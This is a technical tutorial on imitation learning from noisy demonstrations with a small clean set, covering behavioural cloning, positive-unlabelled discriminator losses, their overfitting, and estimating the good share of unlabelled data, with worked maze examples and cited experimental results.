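# Learning from noisy demonstrations with a small clean set: positive-unlabelled methods and how they fail

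## Learning from demonstrations when few are known to be good

Imitation learning methods train a machine-learning system to act by copying recorded behaviour. They are useful when people can demonstrate a task but cannot easily define a reward, a number for how well the system is doing. Most assume that the recordings show the task done well. In practice, people have often checked only a few recordings, and the quality of the many others is unknown.

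A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is what the demonstrator does in that state. Together they make a *state-action pair*. A *demonstration*, also called a trajectory, is a recorded sequence of such pairs. A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Suppose a person steers a figure through a maze with the arrow keys. The state is the figure's position and the walls around it, the actions are steps in four directions, and one run from entrance to exit is one demonstration. Some runs go straight to the exit. In many others, the figure crosses two rooms efficiently, wanders into a dead end, turns back and then finishes well. In *Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) use maze runs to illustrate that a single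 demonstration can contain both efficient and redundant stretches, so a whole demonstration cannot always be labelled simply good or bad.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding errors

The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning. It cuts the demonstrations into state-action pairs, ignores their order, and treats the rest as ordinary supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrated action as the right answer. Training minimises

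$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(a\mid s)\right],$$

the average, over the dataset D, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. If the policy gives probability 0.9 to the step the walker took, that pair adds about 0.1 to the loss. At probability 0.01 it adds 4.6. For continuous actions, such as the movement of a robot arm, the textbook by Santana (2025), *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, uses the squared distance between the predicted and the demonstrated action instead. Neither formula has a term for whether the action was any good.

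Cloning also has a weakness that remains when every demonstration is perfect. Supervised learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. This assumption fails for a policy, because its own actions determine which state comes next. Suppose a cloned maze policy takes one wrong turn into a side room that no demonstration passed through. The training data don't show how to leave, so the next action is close to a guess and may take the policy even further from the demonstrated states. Errors that build on each other in this way are called *compounding errors*, and the mismatch between the states in the data and the states the policy reaches is called *covariate shift*.

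*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derived a bound on the damage from a policy's mistakes, and this bound grows with the square of the task's length. A simple example shows why. Suppose a policy has a one in a thousand chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. It spends about 5 steps off course on average in a 100-step task, and about 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

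How fast errors grow with length depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) review earlier results showing that the growth is at most polynomial for discrete actions. They credit Foster and colleagues (2024) with showing that the logarithmic loss above can sometimes remove the dependence on length. Growth can be worse for continuous actions, such as those of robots. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a smooth, deterministic policy can then make errors in execution that exceed its errors on the training data by a factor exponential in the length, even in systems whose own dynamics damp out disturbances. More elaborate policies can avoid this exponential growth. Plain cloning can too if the expert's data spread widely enough over the possible states, which is one reason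 to want more data than a few perfect runs.

The standard fix is DAgger (dataset aggregation). As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the learner runs its current policy, asks the expert for the correct action in the states it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. This requires an available expert and a setting where a half-trained policy can run safely. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026), which concerns life support for critically ill children, calls this kind of active interaction ethically and practically impossible in a paediatric intensive care unit. The learner there can use only existing records.

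### Where mixed data come from

Robot teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control, is a large source of noisy demonstrations. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, report that novices often complete the task but with inefficient motion, repeated corrections or joints close to their limits. All of these runs would be labelled successes. They also cite BridgeData V2, a collection of more than 60,000 robot trajectories, some of them suboptimal. Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, recruited five people with no technical background and gave each a brief tutorial, without telling them to make mistakes. Many of their demonstrations of long tasks were so flawed that policies trained on them often never succeeded.

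Driving logs have the same problem on a larger scale, since they mix drivers of widely varying and unknown skill (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Imitating the Imperfect*). *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) gives some idea of how much human driving can be improved. A planner that started from the human trajectories and improved on them gained 10.8 points in composite driving score on a selection of poor human drives, compared with 1.6 points on the ordinary test set.

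Medical records also count as demonstrations, with the patient's condition as the state and the treatment as the action. Zhao and colleagues note that unchecked records can contain misdiagnoses, inappropriate drugs and miscalculated doses. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) stresses that clinicians, like students using tutoring software, make both correct and mistaken decisions within the same trajectory. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) points out that if a medical community does not know how to treat a disease, copying its clinicians will not solve the treatment problem. Checking the records is then of limited help, because a clean set chosen by the same community would reflect the same lack of knowledge.

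### The problem, stated exactly

The learner receives two datasets:

- The *clean set* C is small. Its demonstrations come from a policy known to be good.
- The *unlabelled set* U is large. Its demonstrations come from other policies of unknown quality, some perhaps as good as the expert and some much worse. The good share of U, written η and called the *class prior*, is usually unknown.

The learner has no rewards and no labelled failures. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the strict offline version, in which the learner also cannot question the expert or try anything in the environment. The goal is to learn the best possible policy from C and U. In the maze example, C might be ten runs that somebody has watched and approved, and U a thousand runs from whoever happened to play.

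Papers differ on how good the clean runs must be. Zhao and colleagues assume that they follow an optimal policy, while Xu and colleagues allow a suboptimal expert. Either way, C is the learner's only evidence of what good behaviour looks like. *DexDICE* (2026) and *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) still start from scarce expert data and a larger supply of doubtful demonstrations, but each adds another kind of information.

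### Two simple options

Cloning C alone and discarding U would leave the policy with no examples from the side rooms, because the ten straight runs in C cover little beyond the straight route. Compounding errors take the policy into those rooms, and the imperfect runs in U do cover them. A walker who entered a dead end by mistake and got out again has recorded the way out, which is a good action in a state that no perfect run would visit.

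Cloning all the demonstrations would copy the mistakes too, because cloning reproduces how often each action appears in the data. If the walkers in U turned into the dead end 700 times out of 1,000 at some junction, the policy that minimises the loss turns into it about 70% of the time, and adding ten clean runs barely changes that.

Several experiments compare the two options directly. Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) report the largest group in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They cloned robot demonstrations with and without two kinds of extra data: failed or suboptimal attempts, and undirected "play" in which a person moves the objects around.

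| Task | Extra data | Clean only | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-leg furniture assembly, real robot (Huang and colleagues) | suboptimal attempts | 25% success | 0% |
| Lampshade, real robot (Huang and colleagues) | play | 17.5% | 45% |
| Square peg, simulated (Huang and colleagues) | suboptimal attempts | 8% | 34% |
| Square peg, simulated (Huang and colleagues) | play | 18.7% | 0% |
| Object into drawer, real robot (Sojib and colleagues) | flawed attempts | 15% | 15% |
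| FourRoom maze, simulated (Zhao and colleagues) | noisy runs | reward 27.6 | reward 26.7 |

These results don't give practitioners a rule for choosing an option. Even within the square-peg task, the better option depends on what the extra data were. The task's two clean-only figures differ because they come from separate experiments. The maze difference is weak evidence because it is about the size of the variation between training runs.

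In the drawer experiment, Sojib and colleagues had 40 good demonstrations and 20 that imitated common user errors. Adding the bad ones hurt every subtask, cutting success at picking up the object from 45% to 20%, but success on the full task stayed at 15%. That is 3 trials in 20, which is weak evidence that the two training sets work equally well. When they dropped only the segments that their method judged bad, full-task success reached 70%. This suggests that training on only the good demonstrations and training on all of them both wasted much of the data's value.

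Results on hospital data are just as mixed. Islam trained one method on expert records alone and then on all records, and measured how well it predicted clinicians' decisions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the largest and most varied of three datasets, the score rose from 0.845 to 0.858, well within the spread between test splits. It stayed at 0.622 on another dataset and fell from 0.725 to 0.679 on the third.

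So the learner needs to use the good parts of U without the bad ones, and that means scoring them.

### Other ways to know what is good

Some related problems give the learner different information. With *confidence scores*, an expert rates how likely demonstrations are to be good, so the learner has direct evidence about bad behaviour as well as good, but Xu and colleagues think this takes too much expert time for medicine or industry. With *ranked demonstrations*, the learner knows which runs went better than which others. Islam, for instance, weights students' tutoring sessions by how much their test results improved, which was possible because there was a test. With *noisy demonstrations and no clean set*, nobody has identified any demonstrations as good, and methods usually assume that most of the data are good. Sojib and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and explain that if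 poor demonstrations dominate, the dominant pattern their method finds will be the poor one. Pan and colleagues manage without a good majority by using the fact that people of different skill recorded different demonstrations, but they still need at least one answer from an expert to determine which of the two kinds of behaviour their model has separated is good. A clean set provides that information from the start, even when most of U is bad, though it doesn't directly show what bad behaviour looks like.

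### The discriminator, and why the obvious version fails

The usual tool for scoring U is a *discriminator*, a classifier that learns to tell clean data from other data. It takes a state-action pair and returns a number d(s,a) between 0 and 1. Assuming that pairs which look clean are good, this number can be used as a *quality score*, and a cloning method can weight each pair in proportion to its score.

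The obvious way to train one is to label everything in C as 1 and everything in U as 0, and minimise

$$\min_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim C}\left[-\log d(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim U}\left[-\log\left(1-d(s,a)\right)\right].$$

The first term rewards high scores on clean pairs, and the second rewards low scores on unlabelled ones. But U contains some good behaviour, so every direct step towards the exit in an unlabelled run enters the second term as an example of what not to do. The more good runs U contains, the more of these false negatives there are.

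With unlimited data, the harm would be tolerable. The optimal score for a pair would then be c/(c+u), where c and u are its frequencies in the clean and the unlabelled data. Suppose half of U is good. A step that only good walkers take is then half as common in U as in C, so its score is 1/(1 + ½), or about 0.67. That is too low, but still higher than the score of any step that bad walkers also take.

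Real datasets are finite, and where states are continuous, as in robotics, the exact same state almost never occurs twice. A large enough network can therefore lower the loss further by memorising which pairs came from which set. Xu and colleagues describe the end result as a score of 1 for every pair in C and 0 for every pair in U, including successful behaviour. Weighting cloning by this score is the same as cloning the clean set alone, so the learner has only the ten straight runs, which don't show how to leave a side room. Positive-unlabelled learning keeps the discriminator but changes its loss, using the clean set and η to subtract what the good pairs in U wrongly add to the second term.

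## Positive-unlabelled learning: the corrected loss and how it overfits

The correction starts from a simple fact about mixtures. Let c, b and u be the frequencies of a state-action pair in the clean data, in bad data and in the unlabelled data. If the good pairs in U resemble those in C, then

$$u(s,a) = \eta\, c(s,a) + (1-\eta)\, b(s,a).$$

The condition, called the *labelled-at-random assumption*, is that C is a random sample of all the good behaviour in U. It is known in the literature as SCAR, for "selected completely at random". Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, describe it as strong and usually unrealistic, but the derivation fails without it. The derivation also takes η as known, although researchers usually have to estimate it.

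### Deriving the loss

Suppose somebody had labelled every pair in U. A discriminator could then learn in the ordinary way, by minimising

$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\left[-\log d\right] + (1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\left[-\log(1-d)\right].$$

C supplies the first average, and no dataset supplies the second. But the average over a mixture is the weighted sum of the averages over its parts, so the loss from treating all of U as bad splits in two:

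$$\mathbb{E}_{U}\left[-\log(1-d)\right] = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[-\log(1-d)\right] + (1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\left[-\log(1-d)\right].$$

The last term is the missing one. Moving the clean term to the other side isolates it, and substituting the result gives the *unbiased PU loss*:

$$L_{\text{PU}}(d) = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[-\log d\right] + \mathbb{E}_{U}\left[-\log(1-d)\right] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[-\log(1-d)\right].$$

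"Unbiased" means that, for any fixed discriminator, the average of this loss over repeated draws of C and U equals the loss that full labels would give.

Researchers reached this form in two steps. du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, rewrote the error rate so that it needs no negative examples: twice η times the share of clean examples the classifier rejects, plus the share of U it accepts, minus η. Training on that formula works only if the loss is symmetric, meaning that the loss for calling an example good and the loss for calling it bad add up to a constant. The hinge loss, a standard choice, is not symmetric, so it introduces a spurious penalty. When du Plessis and colleagues separated handwritten 0s from 2s, with 80% positives in the unlabelled data, the hinge loss gave an error rate of 14.6% and a symmetric loss gave 5.9%.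 Their *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) removed the penalty by using different losses for positive and unlabelled examples. Log loss is not symmetric either, so it needs the explicit subtraction in the formula above. Xu and colleagues use that formula to train a discriminator on demonstrations.

To find the best score for a single pair, collect the terms in which it appears:

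$$-\eta c \log d - (u-\eta c)\log(1-d).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d^{*}(s,a) = \eta\,\frac{c(s,a)}{u(s,a)}.$$

The *density ratio* c/u measures how much more often the pair occurs in the clean data than in the unlabelled data. Good demonstrators contribute the pair to U with frequency ηc, so d* is the probability that an occurrence of the pair in U came from a good demonstrator.

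### An example with three kinds of move

Suppose walkers at one junction of the maze can step forward, sideways or back, and a fifth of the moves in U are good.

| Move | Good data | Bad data | Unlabelled data | Corrected score | Uncorrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 60% | 0% | 12% | 1 | 0.83 |
| Sideways | 40% | 20% | 24% | 1/3 | 0.63 |
| Back | 0% | 80% | 64% | 0 | 0 |

Sideways steps by good walkers make up 0.2 × 40% = 8% of U, and those by bad walkers make up 0.8 × 20% = 16%. The corrected score is the share of sideways steps that come from good walkers, which is 8/24, or one third. The last column shows c/(c+u), the ideal score of the uncorrected discriminator.

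Both discriminators rank the moves in the same order, and they would with any numbers, because the corrected score ηr and the uncorrected score r/(1+r) both rise with the density ratio r. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the correction can't change which of two pairs scores higher. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) makes the same point for a slightly different setting, in which the labelled examples are a random subset of the positives in a single pool. There, the uncorrected probability differs from the true one by a constant factor, so the uncorrected classifier can rank examples directly.

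The correction does change which moves pass a threshold and how much weight each move gets in cloning. A rule that keeps moves scoring above 0.5 keeps sideways steps under the uncorrected scores but drops them under the corrected ones. In weighted cloning, multiplying each move's frequency in U by its uncorrected score gives 0.10 for forward and 0.15 for sideways, so the cloned policy goes forward 40% of the time and sideways 60%. The corrected scores give 0.12 and 0.08, so the policy goes forward 60% of the time and sideways 40%, as the good walkers do.

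Even this doesn't require the PU loss, because anyone who knows η can convert an uncorrected score n into the corrected score ηn/(1−n) after training. A method that keeps the best-scoring tenth of U needs neither the correction nor η.

So the correction can improve the order only with finite data, where neither discriminator reaches its ideal scores and the loss affects which mistakes remain. The uncorrected loss does more damage as η grows. If 80% of U is good, a pair that only good walkers produce gets an uncorrected score of 0.56, and a pair that is good half the time gets 0.38. The corrected scores are 1 and 0.5. With this wider gap, it takes larger errors to reverse the order, but the subtraction also adds the sampling error of another average, so the correction may improve the order but isn't guaranteed to.

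Elkan and Noto use a small example to show how closely a classifier corrected after training can match one trained with full labels. They drew 500 positive and 1,000 negative points in two dimensions, labelled a fifth of the positives, and used a logistic regression that could not represent the true probabilities exactly. The corrected boundary looked different from the one learned with full labels, but the two agreed closely wherever both classes were dense.

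### Why the corrected loss has no floor

With finite samples, the subtraction creates a problem that the uncorrected loss doesn't have. Take a clean pair that never occurs in U. Apart from division by the number of clean pairs, it contributes

$$-\eta \log d + \eta \log(1-d).$$

As d approaches 1, the first term goes to zero and the second falls without limit. At η = 0.2, the contribution is −0.92 when d is 0.99 and −1.84 when d is 0.9999. In a larger sample, matching pairs in U would add −log(1−d) and hold the score down, but this sample has none.

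The network squashes its raw output z into a score d between 0 and 1. For log loss, the whole expression equals −ηz, so each further unit of z lowers the loss by η, however extreme the score already is. Under the uncorrected loss, the same pair contributes only −log d, which levels off at zero. The correction was meant to protect the good pairs in U, but on a finite sample it strengthens the incentive to memorise C. The linearity in z also makes the 2015 formulation convex, and therefore easy to optimise, for linear models.

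With continuous actions, almost none of the clean pairs appear in U. The remaining protection against overfitting is that the network tends to give similar pairs similar scores, but a very flexible network can score even close neighbours very differently.

Discrete actions don't fully solve the problem. In the maze example, forward steps make up 12% of U, and ηc is also 12%, so their coefficient on −log(1−d) is exactly zero. If forward steps happen to make up only 11% of a sample of U, the coefficient becomes −0.01 and the loss again has no lower bound. Setting η too high has the same effect at any sample size. At η = 0.3, the coefficient for forward steps is 0.12 − 0.18 = −0.06.

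In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) showed the overfitting on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to separate even from odd digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. For comparison, they trained the same network on 100 even and 50 odd labelled digits. The network had about 500 parameters for each labelled digit in the comparison. The PU training loss kept falling and went below zero. On test data, the PU network started out better than the comparison network and ended up worse.

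That experiment used the sigmoid loss, which lies between 0 and 1, so the PU loss could not fall below −η, but the network still overfitted. A bounded loss limits how negative the estimate can become, but the network can still lower the estimate by memorising training examples.

### Stopping the loss at zero

The true loss on bad pairs is an average of non-negative numbers, so a negative estimate of it must be wrong. The *non-negative PU loss* of Kiryo and colleagues replaces such an estimate with zero:

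$$L_{\text{nn}}(d) = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[-\log d\right] + \max\left\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{U}\left[-\log(1-d)\right] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[-\log(1-d)\right]\right\}.$$

Suppose η is 0.2 and every clean pair scores 0.9, so that −log(1−d) is 2.3 on C. If a fifth of U is equally good and scores as high, those pairs alone should raise the average of −log(1−d) over U to at least 0.46. If that average is only 0.10, the difference is −0.36. The discriminator must then be scoring the clean pairs higher than the good pairs hidden in U, as it would if it had memorised the clean pairs.

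The maximum alone doesn't prevent memorisation. A discriminator that gives 1 to everything in C and 0 to everything in U has a non-negative loss of zero, the lowest possible value. Once the second term has reached its floor, the first keeps pushing clean scores towards 1. The training procedure of Kiryo and colleagues therefore does more than apply the maximum. It computes the difference inside the maximum for each mini-batch, a small random portion of C and U used for one update to the network.

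- If the difference is at least −β, the network takes an ordinary step on the unbiased loss. The slack β allows for small negative values that arise by chance in a small batch. With β = 0 there is no tolerance, and with a bounded loss a large enough β brings back the unbiased loss.
- If the difference is below −β, the procedure ignores the rest of the loss and takes a step that raises the difference. This reversed step lowers scores on clean pairs and raises them on unlabelled ones. A factor γ between 0 and 1 scales its size, and γ = 0 skips the batch.

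Smaller batches make the rule stricter, because the estimate from one batch can fall below zero even when the average over all the data doesn't. Kiryo and colleagues used β = 0 and γ = 1 in their experiments, and report that γ matters little with optimisers that adapt their step sizes.

The reversed step corrects an average, so it carries no information about which unlabelled pairs are good. With log loss, it pushes up each unlabelled pair's raw output in proportion to the pair's current score, so pairs that already score high get the largest push, whether or not they are good. If the discriminator has learned a wrong pattern early on, the step can reinforce it.

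### The experiments and the error bound

Kiryo and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), newsgroup posts (20News) and the numerical dataset epsilon. Each PU run used 1,000 labelled positives, with all the training data as the unlabelled set. Over ten random draws, deep networks trained on the unbiased loss overfitted on every dataset, and the non-negative loss prevented this overfitting. On three of the datasets, the non-negative loss also beat ordinary training on the same positives plus between 250 and about 560 labelled negatives, and on the newsgroup posts it roughly matched it.

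They then gave the method wrong values of η, ranging from 0.8 to 1.2 times the true value. Setting η too low generally hurt more than setting it too high, and the best result on CIFAR-10 came from 1.2 times the true value. They explain this by saying that a larger η moves training further from the unbiased loss, which was overfitting. An η tuned for performance may therefore differ from the actual good share of U, so it is not a reliable estimate of data quality.

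The theory gives a guarantee as well. Let n_C and n_U be the numbers of clean and unlabelled examples. With probability at least 1−δ, the trained classifier's loss exceeds that of the best classifier in its class by at most

$$16L\eta\,\mathfrak{R}_C + 8L\,\mathfrak{R}_U + 2K_\delta\left(\frac{2\eta}{\sqrt{n_C}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}}\right) + 2M\eta\,\Delta.$$

Here L limits how steeply the loss changes, M is its largest value, and K_δ = M√(ln(1/δ)/2). The two 𝔑 terms, called Rademacher complexities, measure how well the class can fit random noise on samples of each size. The last term pays for the bias that the maximum introduces. It contains

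$$\Delta = \exp\left(-\frac{2(\alpha/M)^2}{\eta^2/n_C + 1/n_U}\right),$$

which shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, provided that every classifier in the class has a true loss on bad data of at least α > 0. For linear models of bounded size, the whole bound shrinks in proportion to η/√n_C + 1/√n_U.

This bound supports the non-negative loss less than it may appear to. If the network can fit anything, the complexity terms don't shrink with more data and the bound is uninformative, yet the loss was introduced because of very flexible networks. The leading constants are also twice those in the corresponding bound for the unbiased loss. Kiryo and colleagues attribute the doubling to their proof technique rather than to a real disadvantage, but the bound still doesn't show that the floor helps, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

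The bound also assumes that the examples within each set are independent, but neighbouring steps in a demonstration are very similar. With η = 0.2, 1,000 independent clean pairs and 100,000 unlabelled ones, the clean and unlabelled terms of the rate are about 0.006 and 0.003. If the clean pairs instead come from ten runs of 100 steps, and each run counts as only one independent example, the clean term rises to about 0.06. Recording ten more runs would then help much more than sampling the existing ones more finely.

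### What newer PU research has changed

Newer methods have not clearly replaced these losses. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 PU algorithms under the same conditions. None performed best on every dataset and measure, and some early, simple methods performed strongly.

They also found a mistake in the usual test set-up that could easily occur with demonstrations. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs are good, and somebody approves 100 of them and moves them into C. Only 11% of the remaining 900 are good, so a method given η = 0.2 subtracts too much. Wang and colleagues fix this by also including the clean examples in U when they compute the unlabelled part of the loss. The results below come from two ways of dividing the CIFAR-10 photographs into positive and negative classes. AUC is the probability that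 a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

| Loss | Clean examples also in U | Accuracy, task 1 | AUC, task 1 | Accuracy, task 2 | AUC, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | no | 80.2% | 88.7% | 66.2% | 76.5% |
| Unbiased | yes | 85.9% | 92.7% | 77.2% | 85.2% |
| Non-negative | no | 82.0% | 92.6% | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| Non-negative | yes | 85.5% | 92.2% | 77.7% | 84.8% |

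With the non-negative loss, the fix raises accuracy by about 3.5 points on both tasks, while AUC falls slightly. The threshold improves but the ranking doesn't, as the equal-ranking result would suggest. With the unbiased loss, the ranking improves too, and AUC rises by 4 and 9 points. This is probably because too large an η leaves the loss unbounded below on clearly good examples, and the fix removes the excess in η.

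After the fix, the unbiased and non-negative losses perform almost equally well, which seems to conflict with the severe overfitting in the 2017 experiments. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on held-out positive and unlabelled data. In the 2017 digit experiment, unbiased training started well and deteriorated later, so stopping at the right time can avoid much of the decline. The non-negative loss still looks safer when η may be wrong, since its performance dropped far less without the fix on task 2.

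Negative estimates are a problem for any method that uses this kind of subtraction. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) extends PU learning to several known classes and still needs a floor at zero. In *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) correct the unbiased losses for other incomplete labels to counter overfitting. One example is a label that names only a class the example does not belong to.

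Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, replace the floor with targets. If the losses for "good" and "bad" always sum to 1, a perfect discriminator has an average loss of exactly η when all of U is treated as bad. Their method penalises deviations above or below this target and others like it. They report consistent gains and less overfitting. But the method needs such a symmetric loss, which excludes log loss, and the targets are right only if good and bad examples never overlap. They do overlap in the maze, where two thirds of sideways steps are bad. The discriminator with the fewest errors therefore classifies all sideways steps as bad, and its average loss is 0.12 instead of the target 0.2.

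Zavitsanos and Paliouras study cases where good examples are rare in U and hard to tell from bad ones. They keep the non-negative loss but replace log loss with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right. They report state-of-the-art results on imbalanced datasets, and their method could suit a U that consists mostly of failures. However, the best output under focal loss is no longer η times the density ratio, so a cloning method can't treat it as the probability that a pair is good.

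Another way to limit overfitting is to restrict the classifier's input so that it can hardly memorise individual examples. In *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, Yang and Pajarinen (2025) use non-negative PU learning on recorded robot data to judge whether a goal is reachable from a given state and action. Their positives are goals the robot reached later in the same recording, and their unlabelled examples pair states with random goals. The classifier is a logistic regression whose only input is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal, so it can be only as good as that estimate. Using its scores to choose training goals improved performance on one simulated hand-manipulation task by nearly 50%.

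No redesign of the loss removes the need for clean data. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, studied the case where η is known, the labelled-at-random assumption holds, and no classifier in the chosen class is perfect. They proved that the required numbers of clean and unlabelled examples both grow roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable excess error, so halving ε takes about four times as many of each. The 2015 method already nearly matches this rate.

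If η is unknown, more data may not bring the learner's error down to the best classifier's. Mansouri and Ben-David show that, without further assumptions, the best possible guarantee is an error close to the best classifier's error times the ratio of the larger of η and 1−η to the smaller. At η = 0.2 that ratio is 4, so if the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the learner's error is only guaranteed to be near 20% or lower.

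## Estimating how much of the unlabelled data is good

The PU loss needs a value for η, but C and U alone don't determine one. Any unlabelled set could have come entirely from bad walkers whose movements happened to follow the observed distribution. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, give the general construction, which relabels some of the good behaviour as bad and lowers η to match. This leaves the distribution of U unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the two explanations.

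The data can rule out values that are too high. Subtracting ηc from u has to leave a possible set of bad behaviour, so no frequency may fall below zero. The largest η that passes this test is

$$\eta_{\max} = \min_{c>0} \frac{u}{c} = \eta + (1-\eta)\,\min_{c>0}\frac{b}{c}.$$

The second form comes from substituting the mixture equation for u. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) defines this value as the *maximal proportion*. It equals the true η only if the last minimum is zero, which means that good demonstrators do something that bad ones never do, or do vanishingly rarely by comparison. Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced this condition, known as *irreducibility*, in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010). Forward steps satisfy it in the original maze example because they make up 60% of good moves and no bad moves. They also make up 12% of U, so the estimate is 12/60,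 which is the correct 0.2.

An *anchor region* is a stronger requirement than irreducibility. It is a set of behaviour that makes up a fixed share of the good data and never occurs in the bad data. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives a case where irreducibility holds without an anchor region. Suppose a measurement follows bell curves of equal width for good and bad drivers, with the good average one standard deviation higher. Far enough into the upper tail, almost every observation is good, so η is identifiable in principle. But bad observations become 100 times rarer than good ones only at about 4.1 standard deviations above the good average, and roughly one good observation in 50,000 lies that far out.

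### When bad demonstrators also make good moves

Now suppose that bad walkers at the junction step forward 10% of the time, sideways 20% and back 70%. Good walkers behave as before and still make a fifth of the moves, so U contains 20% forward steps, 24% sideways and 56% back. All of these splits fit U exactly:

| Assumed η | Bad moves: forward / sideways / back | Score of forward | Score of sideways |
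|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% / 24% / 56% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 16% / 22% / 62% | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 (true) | 10% / 20% / 70% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 (maximal) | 0% / 16% / 84% | 1.00 | 0.56 |

An estimator that picks the largest possible value of η returns 1/3. With this estimate, forward steps look certain to be good and sideways steps pass a threshold of 0.5, although bad walkers take two in five of the forward steps and two in three of the sideways ones. The mistake can't be detected from C and U, because the data would be the same in a maze where η really is 1/3 and bad walkers never step forward.

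This kind of overlap is probably normal in demonstrations. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) shows that irreducibility fails whenever no observation is certain to be good. One of its examples is predicting who will buy a product, where no customer profile guarantees a purchase. Similarly, bad maze runs contain efficient stretches, so a single step forward doesn't guarantee that the run is good.

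Scoring longer pieces of behaviour would help. If moves were independent, three forward steps in a row would make up 21.6% of good triples and 0.1% of bad ones, and the maximal proportion would fall from 0.33 to about 0.204. However, longer sequences are harder to model, and each run contains fewer separate ones.

With overlap, an estimate of the maximal proportion is best read as an upper limit on the good share, and even that depends on the labelled-at-random assumption. If whoever chose C preferred fast runs, so that 80% of its moves were forward steps, the estimate for the original maze without overlap would be 12/80 = 0.15, which is below the true share.

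### Three estimators

Blanchard and colleagues apply the formula directly, dividing each region's share of U by its share of C and taking the smallest ratio over many regions of behaviour. In a finite sample, some tiny region will contain clean examples and no unlabelled ones by chance, which would make the estimate zero. To prevent this, their estimator allows for sampling error in both shares and limits how complicated the regions can be.

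Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, explain why this estimator is hard to use. It converges to the true value under irreducibility, but can do so arbitrarily slowly, and computing the minimum over all those regions is infeasible. A later version that searches only simple regions, such as balls, takes on the order of N^d operations for N examples with d features, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 examples with 10 features.

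Their own method avoids searching over regions. A *kernel* implicitly turns each example into a long vector of features, and the average vector φ summarises a dataset. For a guess η̂, the algorithm computes what the average of the bad data would have to be:

$$\frac{\varphi(U)-\hat\eta\,\varphi(C)}{1-\hat\eta}.$$

It then measures the distance from this vector to the nearest weighted average of the observed examples, using non-negative weights that sum to 1. The distance should stay close to zero up to the maximal proportion and grow above it, where the required bad data become impossible. In the overlapping maze, a guess of 0.4 would require bad walkers to make −7% of their moves forward.

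A binary search finds the guess at which the distance starts to climb. The search needs a threshold for how steep the climb must be, but the range the theory recommends depends on the unknown η, so Ramaswamy and colleagues tried two rules of thumb for choosing it. With samples of 400 to 3,200 examples, their method performed about as well as the alternatives or better on five of six standard datasets.

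Garg and colleagues reduce each example to a single number, the output of an ordinary discriminator. Their *Best Bin Estimation* has four steps:

1. Train the discriminator on part of C and U, treating U as bad.
2. Use it to score the remaining clean and unlabelled examples.
3. For each threshold t, compute the shares of clean and unlabelled examples that score at least t, written q_C(t) and q_U(t).
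4. Choose the threshold that minimises q_U/q_C plus a penalty for sampling error, and report q_U/q_C at that threshold.

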